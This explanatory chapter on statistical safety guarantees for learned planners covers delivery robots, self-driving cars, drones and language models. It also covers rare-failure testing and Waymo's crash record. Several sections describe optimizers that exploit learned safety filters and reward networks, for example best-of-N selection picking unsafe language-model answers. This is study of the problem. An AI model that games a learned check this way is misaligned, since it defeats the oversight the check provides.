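The pandemic, the second hospital and the slippery floor all changed the data from outside. A robot also changes the data when it acts on its predictions. It carries out the plan that looks best, which is not a typical plan, and people nearby react to what it does. If it predicts far ahead, it also has to base later predictions on earlier ones.

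### An accurate checker and an unsafe choice

Suppose the delivery robot's planner generates 1,000 candidate routes across a busy square, of which 100 are safe. A learned checker passes every safe route and 1% of the unsafe ones. It misjudges only 9 of the 1,000 routes, but those 9 unsafe routes make up about 8% of the 109 it passes.

A robot that picked one of the 109 at random would take an unsafe route 8% of the time. But it picks the fastest, and unsafe routes tend to be fast because they cut close to people. In the worst case, every unsafe route is faster than every safe one, and the robot takes an unsafe route whenever at least one gets past the checker. If the checker's mistakes are independent, this happens with probability

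$$1 - 0.99^{900} \approx 99.99\%.$$

With 100 candidates, 90 of them unsafe, the probability would be 60%, and with 10 candidates it would be 9%. A faster computer can consider more routes, so it makes this robot more dangerous.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that unsafe candidates can be chosen even when they are worse than the safe ones. In its simulation, 39% of candidates are safe, 1% are unsafe but pass the filter, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe candidates have a true value of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. Candidates are ranked by a score with random error, whose standard deviation is 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. When only one candidate was drawn at a time, 2.3% of those that passed were unsafe. When 8,192 were drawn, the chosen one was unsafe 99.96% of the time. With that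 many draws, about 80 unsafe candidates pass, and the highest score among them is about 2.6 on average, compared with about 1.5 among the roughly 3,200 safe ones.

A better filter only delays the problem. If a share ε of all candidates is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe candidate, the chosen one is unsafe with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of candidates reaches

$$N = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

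On the square, ε is 0.9%, so about 510 routes are enough for a 99% chance. A filter that made a tenth as many mistakes would raise the number of routes needed to about 5,100.

Searching through more candidate answers can raise or lower the risk of choosing an unsafe one. Wachi and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from test sets of harmful requests. One learned model filtered the answers for safety, another ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged whether the top answer was unsafe. The unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a different ranking model and everything else the same, it fell to 6.8%. The risk therefore depends on how the ranking model scores the unsafe answers that the filter passes, and the filter's error rate does not measure that.

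One remedy is to limit how strongly the choice favours the top scores. If the robot picks at random from the faster half of the 109 routes, at most 9 of about 54 are unsafe, or 17%. The robot gives up some speed and still cannot tell which nine routes are unsafe. Wachi and colleagues use a smoother version, which kept the unsafe share lower than taking the top answer did in the simulation and with the first ranking model. With the second, the unsafe share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for taking the top answer.

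### Why checks on typical plans give no warning

Selection causes errors even when a model has no bias. Suppose 100 routes all have a true clearance of 1 m, and the model's errors average zero on each route, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The route that looks best will have a predicted clearance of about 1.25 m. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *SAFER* (2026) plans for self-driving cars with a learned model and restates the curse for that setting.

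A margin calibrated on randomly chosen routes does not help much. With normally distributed errors, a margin of 13 cm covers the overestimate on 90% of routes. But the robot has picked the route with the largest overestimate of the 100, which exceeds 13 cm with probability $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99%. The calibration was correct for routes drawn at random, but the chosen route is not exchangeable with them.

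In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the effect in simulated robots. Their planner samples 256 variations on a plan that imitates demonstrations, and a network trained on people's comparisons of video clips scores each one. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The imitated plan alone opened it every time. A network trained on one person's 300 comparisons agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing, but when the planner relied heavily on that network's scores, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs and the true return, a measure of task performance, was 76% lower than with the imitated plan. A planner can exploit a learned safety score in the same way, although this experiment measured task success rather than safety.

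The held-out test gave no warning because it used typical clips. Another network for the drawer had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but on the planner's own proposals its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. Bakshi and Bose prove how large the resulting error can be. If σ is the spread of the network's errors across the N proposals, and the planner chooses evenly among the k with the highest scores, then

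$$\left|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1}.$$

When the chosen plan is the best of 256 proposals, its error can be about 16 times the typical error, because the error can grow with the square root of the number of proposals.

One remedy is to test the network on the planner's own proposals. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of these by true return and used the result to limit how hard the planner searches. On the drawer and a similar task, the robot then succeeded in every run and kept 86–94% of the imitated plan's return. A robot in use has no access to the true return, so a person would have to do the ranking. When the person who had labelled the training clips did so, the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, partly because a person cannot detect a bias that they share with the network. Using half of 500 labels on the planner's own trajectories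 helped more. When this was combined with an ensemble that gives lower scores to plans on which its members disagree, the arm opened the drawer in all 10 runs.

Better search does not always make a planner exploit its model more. In a window-opening task, harder search helped at every number of labels. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that search in different ways and reports that predicted return exceeded actual return by about 2 points for all of them. The overestimate was no larger for a planner that also follows the model's gradients, and so might find its errors more easily, than for one that only samples. This is evidence that following gradients does not make exploitation much worse. But all the planners choose the plan that looks best, so the comparison can't show how much of the shared overestimate comes from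 that choice.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) explains that even a calibrated forecast can give a biased estimate of how good a plan is. Suppose a car's forecast of walking speed is 0.2 m/s too low near schools and 0.2 m/s too high elsewhere, so the errors cancel on average. If the car's plan depends more on walking speed near schools, the errors don't cancel in its estimate of how good the plan is. In Preciado's simulation, recalibrating with weights that reflect how much each error matters to the plan reduced the control cost by 2.6%, but a generic correction of the same size reduced it by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions. Preciado also certifies some forecasts for a range of changes in how often each situation occurs, provided that outcomes within each situation don't change, as they would if a pedestrian reacted to the car.

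### A pedestrian who reacts

The tube that Lindemann and colleagues draw around a pedestrian's predicted path is valid only if people walk the same way whatever the robot does. Suppose the robot is a car that keeps far from a pedestrian while engineers record her. She hardly reacts, so the recordings yield a narrow tube. The car then plans a path closer to her, she steps aside, and the tube no longer contains her. New recordings give a different tube, which leads to another plan.

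Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this endogenous distribution shift and gives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges. But convergence alone does not protect the people whom the car meets before it gets there. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore seek a guarantee for each new plan. Their method works in episodes:

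1. The engineers start with a radius $r_0$ for the tube that they assume is large enough, and compute a plan $\pi_0$ that keeps the car outside it.
2. In episode j, the car carries out plan $\pi_j$ many times. For each run, the engineers record the pedestrian's largest distance from her predicted path, and they take a high quantile $q_j$ of these distances.
3. They assume that changing the plan moves the pedestrian's path by at most β times the largest change in the car's control input. The next radius must therefore satisfy

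$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|.$$

4. They compute the next plan with this radius and repeat from step 2.

Step 3 is circular, because the next plan depends on the next radius. To get round this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that the planner's output changes by at most L for each metre of radius. With κ = βL below 1, the smallest radius that is sure to be large enough is

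$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the current radius is 2 m, the recordings support 1 m, and κ = 0.5. The next radius is then 1.33 m. The extra 0.33 m is the furthest the pedestrian could move in response when the radius shrinks by 0.67 m.

The result guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the recordings, that the next plan is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of runs. For α = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,000 runs, $q_j$ is the 939th smallest distance. The 5% applies to each update separately, and over 20 updates these chances of failure can add up to 100%, so Boole's inequality gives no guarantee for all 20 together. Setting δ to 0.25% would give 95% confidence in all 20 and would only require using the 955th smallest distance instead.

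### What the two simulations show

In the first simulation, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, but the predictor assumes she keeps walking straight. With the corrected radius, the tube shrank from its large starting size to about 0.78 distance units, and both the tube's coverage and the share of safe runs stayed at the 90% target. Without the correction for the change of plan, the tube's coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius settled. Two rules that never recalibrated used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to almost zero.

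The certificate does fail in these cases, but the car does not necessarily hit the pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian leaves the tube because she moves away in response to the car, which may well miss her by more than planned. A pedestrian who froze or ran back to the kerb would be a harder test.

In the second simulation, one drone flies among five others. The radius began at 8 m and the first recordings gave a radius of 1.31 m, so with κ = 0.6 the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After five updates, the radius was 1.02 m. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and the tubes' coverage stayed above 90%.

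There were no collisions in this simulation with either the method or the three simpler rules. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and so hardly changed their behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce an overcautious margin, but it provides little evidence about whether the correction prevents accidents. The experiment also goes beyond the theory in two ways. First, the proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3. Second, the radius is the largest of five margins, one for each neighbouring drone, so each drone stays inside its own tube at least 90% of the time. By Boole's inequality, the chance that all five stay inside could be as low as 50%.

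### Who could check the assumptions

The method does not require data to be exchangeable from one episode to the next, but it does require other assumptions, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Assumption | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The starting radius is large enough | The maker, by using a radius that nobody could walk in the time available, if the car can still move |
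| Runs within an episode are independent, and only the car's plan changes between episodes | The maker in part, by comparing weather, time of day and crowds, though other changes may go unnoticed |
| The planner's output changes by at most L per metre of radius | The maker, because the planner is its own software |
| The planner finds a path outside the tube | The software, before each new plan |
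| People's paths move by at most β per unit of change in the control input | Nobody directly, except by experiments on people |

The last assumption excludes sudden changes of mind. A pedestrian might ignore a car that will pass 2 m in front of her but turn back if it will pass at 1.9 m. A 0.1 m change in the car's plan would then change her path by the width of the road, so β would have to be very large.

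Even when everyone's behaviour is known, the formula for β may be too cautious to use. It multiplies the possible reaction at every step, so β can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated pedestrian, β is roughly 190 over the 50 steps if she and the car stay at least 0.8 units apart. According to the formula, a change of 0.1 in the car's speed could therefore move her 19 units, but the simulated push is too weak to move her more than 5 units in that time.

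Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from data instead, by trying a range of radii and taking the steepest change in people's paths. This reduces confidence somewhat, and engineers must try the plans on people before they know the margin that would make the plans safe.

### Robots that react to one another

The assumption about reactions is easier to defend when engineers have built everything that reacts. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore treat each mission as one data point, with one score per class of robot. If at least four of five robots must stay within their margin, the score is the fourth smallest of the five errors.

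If missions meet the requirement 90% of the time, the guarantee ensures only that a robot picked at random is within its margin at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together, and the margin covers the difference between the force a drone applies and the force it intended. Cherenson and Panagou calculated from the drones' control rules and the limits on their errors how much a change of margins could increase that difference. In simulated missions, the actual increases all stayed below the calculated limit. After five rounds of 500 missions, the results were as follows, with a target of 90%:

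| Drones | Starting margin | Final margin | Missions within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.5 N | 0.159 N | 99.93% |
| Heavy | 1.5 N | 1.481 N | 96.11% |

The method reduced the light drones' margin by almost nine tenths and left the heavy drones' margin nearly unchanged. The proof still requires valid starting margins, because the software returns to them whenever it finds no acceptable update. It also requires correct limits on each drone's errors. A manufacturer can check these limits with bench tests, but could not do the same for a pedestrian.

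### Imagined futures

A robot can try to predict everything, including reactions to its own actions, with a learned world model that forecasts its next observation. To look further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were an observation. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 cm and enlarges the existing error by 10%. The total error is 16 cm after 10 steps and 11.6 m after 50. A 1 cm margin calibrated on single steps would be correct for the next step but far too small for planning many steps ahead.

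In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) forecast camera images and pass them to a second network, which estimates whether the vehicle will be safe. As forecasting errors accumulate, the images look less like those the second network was trained on, and its risk estimates become miscalibrated. They adapt that network to the forecast images without new labels and report far fewer false positives. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that planners can add to the problem by favouring actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

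Cao and Bansal's safety filter steered a simulated car away from an obstacle in a slippery zone. It judges each action by the lowest safety value among states within an adaptive radius of the predicted next state. This learned value falls below zero when the world model predicts that no action can prevent an accident. If the lowest value is too low, a backup policy takes over. The safety value is learned from futures generated by the world model, so a wrong model makes the value wrong too.

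Let m be the share of the T time steps in a run at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. By their theorem, the following limit holds with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$:

$$m \le \alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here α is the target miss rate of adaptive conformal inference, which sets the radius, and λ is its step size. $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the error rates allowed in setting the cap on the radius from recorded runs. With the values used for the simulated robot arm, the bound is 30% + 17/T and holds with probability 95%. In a 100-step run, this allows the radius to be too small at up to 47 steps. For the real robot arm, the bound is 45% + 17/T and holds with probability only 75%.

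The theorem doesn't restrict which steps these are, so they could be the ones just before an accident. It also covers only the error in the next prediction. The safety value at each state within the radius still depends on a long imagined future generated by the uncorrected world model.

The test results are much better than one would expect from the theorem. In the simulation, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, the pessimistic filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, the arm completed the task most often with the pessimistic filter. Another filter, which treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had fewer failures in those conditions, but the arm often stalled when using it.

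They then ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded movements that had either succeeded or failed. With camera images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the pessimistic filter rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best rival method. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the filter that avoids unfamiliar states also rescued many throws, while two other methods mostly failed. Because the movements were recorded, these tests do not show how a live controller would continue after the filter steps in.

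Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter can break the theorem's assumption that new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. If the recordings contain no recovery manoeuvres, every intervention takes the robot into situations unlike those used to set the cap. The maker could record new runs with the filter on, but these would give a new cap, which would change when the filter intervenes and so change the data again.

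## How small a failure probability data can support

Most experiments described so far allowed failure probabilities between 1% and 20%, which is acceptable in a simulation but not on a motorway. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) lists the lowest failure probabilities found in research on planning for robots and cars that move among people: 0.1% for Gaussian processes, 1% for several other methods and 5% for Bayesian neural networks. A car with a 0.1% chance of failure in each ten-second window will break its safety limits about once every three hours.

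Cheng and colleagues use US accident statistics to estimate that human drivers have a failure probability below one in 10 million per window. They argue that a self-driving car needs a failure probability α of at most one in 100 million, which is one violation in about 32 years of non-stop driving.

### Ten seconds on a German motorway

To test whether learned models can support such a small failure probability, Cheng and colleagues used highD, a dataset of car movements filmed by drones above German motorways, and cut the recordings into ten-second pieces. Each model had to use the first two seconds of a piece, along with the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, to predict a region that the car would stay inside with a stated probability.

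The test conditions were much easier than real driving. Every test situation had close matches in the training data, with positions within two feet of each other during the first two seconds, so there was no distribution shift. The models received the lane each car was heading for as an input. A prediction counted as wrong only if the car left the predicted region within two seconds, because a real planner would have made a new plan by then.

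Even so, the best-fitting normal distribution gave usable regions only for α of about 1% or more. For smaller α, the observed violation rate was far from α, and mixtures of two to four normal distributions did no better. The regions also became too large to use. At five standard deviations, which Cheng and colleagues equate with α of roughly one in 10 million, the region spread into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive alongside.

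Quantile bounds assume no particular shape for the distribution. Each is the tightest tube around the recorded paths that leaves out a share α of them. They were more accurate than bounds based on a normal distribution for α above 10%, but got rapidly worse as α fell. In a test on artificial data that used a million training points and drew its test points from exactly the same distribution, they were accurate only for α down to about 0.1%.

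The smallest α at which the quantile bounds were accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data, so reducing it tenfold took ten times as many recordings. Cheng and colleagues extrapolated this trend to an α of one in 100 million and estimated that it would require trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The exact figure is uncertain because the extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but there are good theoretical reasons for the trend.

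### What the assumed shape adds

An event that happens once in a million windows will appear about once in a million recordings, which is too few to estimate its rate well. Cheng and colleagues also cite a theorem from learning theory that the number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to 1/α, and they conclude that no other method can scale better. Their conclusion holds for methods that must work for any distribution. A method that assumes a shape for the distribution of rare errors can work with far less data, but its answer then comes largely from that assumption.

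Suppose a model's errors in a car's position have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The table shows how large a margin the planner needs.

| Assumed shape of the errors | Margin for α = 1% | Margin for α = one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.3 m | 2.9 m |
| Laplace distribution, which gives large errors more probability | 1.6 m | 6.5 m |
| None | 5 m | 5,000 m |

At a failure probability of 1%, the margins for the two named distributions differ by 30 cm. If the planner uses the 2.9 m margin but the errors follow the Laplace distribution, the car breaks its limits about once every nine hours instead of once in 32 years.

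The recordings may not show which shape is right. If one driver in 10,000 swerves without warning, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 recordings contain no swerve, and a normal distribution may then fit them very well. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added irregular noise to artificial data. At low α, violations were about ten times as frequent as the fitted normal distribution implied, and more training data did not help.

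The last row of the table uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/k² of outcomes lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) used it in a guarantee for a car that learns to turn at junctions, because the largest error along a path does not follow a normal distribution. They also assume that other drivers try to avoid a crash, so their deviations are not purely random. In their worked example, this assumption lowers the bound from 5.6% to 0.85% if errors are equally likely in both directions. That is still 850,000 times the rate that Cheng and colleagues ask for.

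Scenario optimisation also assumes no shape for the distribution. It draws a region around all the recorded cases and derives α from their number. With 40,000 trajectories, Cheng and colleagues reached an α of about one in 10,000. The smallest error level that a conformal calibration set allows is likewise inversely related to the number of cases, so reaching one in 100 million would take about 100 million cases.

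### Newer methods for rare failures

Later studies of physical systems describe much the same difficulty. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, call it the curse of rarity and find that existing predictors of dangerous events either raise too many alarms or miss events. Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, point out that engineers may have tens of thousands of examples of normal operation but only seconds of data from before a failure. Their method learns from such small samples, and they applied it to the 2022 collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule. This can help explain a failure, but a rate estimated from a single event is very imprecise, with the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval about 220 times the lower end.

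Research on language models has made more progress, because engineers can query the same model as often as they like. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave over many more prompts. Counting harmful answers reveals little when nearly every answer is harmless, so they estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer and studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

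Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of $10^{-1}$. A robot's maker could extrapolate from near misses in a similar way, using the smallest clearance at each crossing.

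Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts rather than only the worst. But the average error was a factor of about 50 ($10^{1.7}$). If both figures describe the same forecasts, the misses larger than a factor of ten averaged a factor of at least 3,000. The forecast is therefore too imprecise for a certificate, though it is useful as an early warning. The method also assumes a shape for the tail and that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

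Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples instead, with a technique called importance sampling. In a traffic simulator, it would work like this. If simulated pedestrians step out once in 10,000 encounters, the engineers raise this to once in ten, and then count each resulting collision as a thousandth of one. They see many collisions and still obtain the right rate. Angell and colleagues do the same with an altered language model that gives harmful answers more readily, and weight each answer by

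$$\frac{\text{its probability under the original model}}{\text{its probability under the altered model}}.$$

They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling requires, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that probability, an ordinary sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a prompt's wording could shift the probability by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability in general use.

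This narrows the conclusion of Cheng and colleagues for systems that engineers can sample at will. It does not help with the motorway, because the weights require the true probability of each event, which engineers can calculate for a language model's outputs but not for a pedestrian's movements.

### Three hundred million clean windows

Engineers can also skip the model of human behaviour and count how often the finished system fails. If the true failure rate is α and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is $(1-\alpha)^n$. This drops to 5% when

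$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\alpha} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}.$$

After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive it for self-driving cars in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, and note that 99.99% confidence requires replacing the 3 with about 9.

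For a failure rate of one in 100 million, the test needs 300 million windows without a failure, or about 830,000 hours. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would finish in 83 days. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 470 million windows. Even a car ten times as safe as required has a 26% chance of at least one failure during the original test.

At 100 km/h, 830,000 hours is 83 million kilometres, far less than the trillions that Cheng and colleagues projected. Much of the difference is probably because the test measures one rate averaged over all situations, while the motorway models had to be accurate for each kind of situation, using only recordings that closely resembled it. The rule of three therefore has the weakness of a marginal guarantee, since all the failures could occur on one kind of road or with one kind of pedestrian.

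Outcome tests are also easy to score, because a crash is obvious. Testing only the software that recognises road users requires labelled images to compare with its output. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving this software safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion images, and that labelling them by hand would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual output. Their estimate assumes that the system must be ten times safer than human drivers and that recognition errors may account for half of the permitted risk. AI could label the images for much less, but the test would then depend on another learned model.

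### What 271 million driverless miles support

The largest outcome test so far is Waymo's robotaxi service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower. These figures include all such crashes, regardless of fault. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

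The published percentages imply three serious crashes. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour, which is a guess, they drove for about 4.9 billion ten-second windows. With 95% confidence, the rate of serious crashes is then below about 1.6 per billion windows. Counting outcomes therefore supports a rate below one in 100 million, which the learned models of human driving could not do. A crash is rarer than a car leaving its predicted region, but it is the event that matters to the public.

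The evidence gets weaker as soon as one divides it. Waymo had no serious crashes in three of its cities, so the rule of three applies directly:

| City | Million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles is at most | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving as far as Waymo has in Atlanta without a serious crash, so the absence of serious crashes there does not yet show that Waymo is safer. Waymo acknowledges that its data from all cities combined do not settle whether it causes fewer deaths. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that an average German driver causes at most one death per 250 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it does better, and Waymo has driven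 about 437 million.

The record also pools many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of MIT, who cautions that constant changes to the cars and their software make firm conclusions difficult. A new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show from its own record that it beats the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so this would take only weeks or months, but the public would share the road with the new version in the meantime. Waymo answers that it checks each version before release and that the crash record confirms these checks work. This argument is fair for versions and places similar to the earlier ones.

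Freeway driving was not similar to the driving in Waymo's comparison, which covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles. The cities in the comparison also have no appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that California then called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. Similar incidents in May had led to corrections, but the cars still entered construction zones.

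Waymo reported no injuries or collisions, so these events would not have appeared among the injury crashes in any case. The trials are also not independent, because the cars run the same software, and three of them made the same mistake at the same closure. A million uneventful miles on ordinary streets provide little evidence about how that software handles a closed lane.

### Two checks that fail together

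Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to support a failure probability of one in 100 million. Suppose the delivery robot has two separate systems for detecting pedestrians, each of which misses one in 10,000, and it brakes if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. The maker can then test each system separately, and about 37,000 trials of each without a miss give 95% confidence that both miss rates are at most one in 10,000. Testing the pair together would take 300 million trials without a joint miss.

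If the misses have a correlation ρ, and each system fails with a small probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues show that the probability of a joint failure is about

$$\rho\,p + p^2.$$

With p = 1/10,000, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the joint failure rate to about one in a million, a hundred times the intended figure. With a correlation of 0.6, the rate is about six in 100,000, and the second system catches only four in ten of the first system's misses.

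Gottschalk and colleagues measured such correlations in pairs of small image-recognition networks. On handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. The networks that learned from separate images were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of letters, but the measured correlation implies about 6%. Using different network designs made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different mistakes could reduce the correlation to zero, but made each network less accurate.

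Showing the networks an object from different sides, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but their failures were still far from independent. These networks fail far more often than a safety system would, so the correlations for very rare failures may be different. But a maker that wants to rely on low correlation has to demonstrate it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about 270 million cases in the example, nearly as many as testing the pair directly.

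Cheng and colleagues consider it fair to assume that sensors fail independently, but not that predictions of human behaviour do. A camera and a radar may well fail for different reasons, but two programs that predict where a pedestrian will walk are likely to both be wrong when she turns back for a dropped glove.

### Rules in place of learned tails

Cheng and colleagues suggest that engineers rule out the rarest behaviour by a contract instead of trying to learn it. A contract is an explicit rule that every road user must follow as long as the others do. For example, a rule might forbid drivers to mislead each other about their intentions, so a driver who has begun to yield to a merging car may not then speed up and hit it. Learned models would still predict what people usually do, and the contract would limit how far people may depart from those predictions. The planner then needs no probability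 for a deliberate ramming, and its margins can stay small enough for cars to drive side by side.

A rule of this kind is easier to examine than a fitted tail. A regulator can read it, and an accident investigator can establish whether somebody broke it. Unlike a probability, it also makes clear who was at fault. But people break rules, and Cheng and colleagues admit that they are trading one challenge for another. If drivers break the rule about yielding once in a million windows, and the car cannot avoid a crash when they do, its failure rate is a hundred times the target of one in 100 million. Somebody would again have to watch 300 million windows to show by counting alone that drivers break the rule less often than that target.

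## Adding the chance that the assumptions are false

However small a failure probability the maker certifies, the reasoning behind the figure may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Suppose a safety report puts the probability of such a disaster at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A stands for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

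$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(X \mid \text{not } A).$$

In their example, the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would almost certainly be the reason.

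### A 1% certificate

Certificates for learned systems usually allow much larger failure probabilities, but their assumptions are also more doubtful. Suppose the delivery robot's maker has a certificate that at most 1% of test programmes will break the safety limit. It is 90% sure that the assumptions hold, and expects 13% of programmes to break the limit if they don't. The 13% comes from the worst function in the SafeOpt simulations with an understated norm, and is only an illustration. The overall probability is

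$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 13\% = 2.2\%.$$

More than half of this comes from the 10% chance that the assumptions are false. The table shows what the maker could gain from various improvements.

| Certified failure probability | Chance that the assumptions are false | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 1.75% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 10% | 1.3% |
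| One in a million | 5% | 0.65% |

A certificate can state a very small failure probability with only slightly wider error bars. In the Gaussian process bound with a norm of 10, lowering the certified probability from 1% to one in a million widened the error bars by only about 2%. The maker could print the smaller number on the certificate, but the robot would still have a 1.3% chance of breaking the limit.

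The certificate's 1% is a share of repeated test programmes, but the 2.2% is a degree of belief because it depends on the 90%, which is somebody's degree of belief.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its general theory, the specific model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Each can fail separately, and learned guarantees have failed in all three ways.

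| Part | A historical failure | A failure of a learned guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating | The method treats people's movements as draws from one fixed distribution, but people react to the robot |
| Model | A 1954 nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected a reaction of lithium-7 | The true function has a larger norm than the engineers assumed, or is not among the candidate models |
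| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another metric ones | The software uses a constant β of 2 in place of the formula from the proof |

If calculation errors are independent of the other two, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

$$P(A) = P(\text{theory})\,P(\text{model} \mid \text{theory})\,P(\text{calculation}).$$

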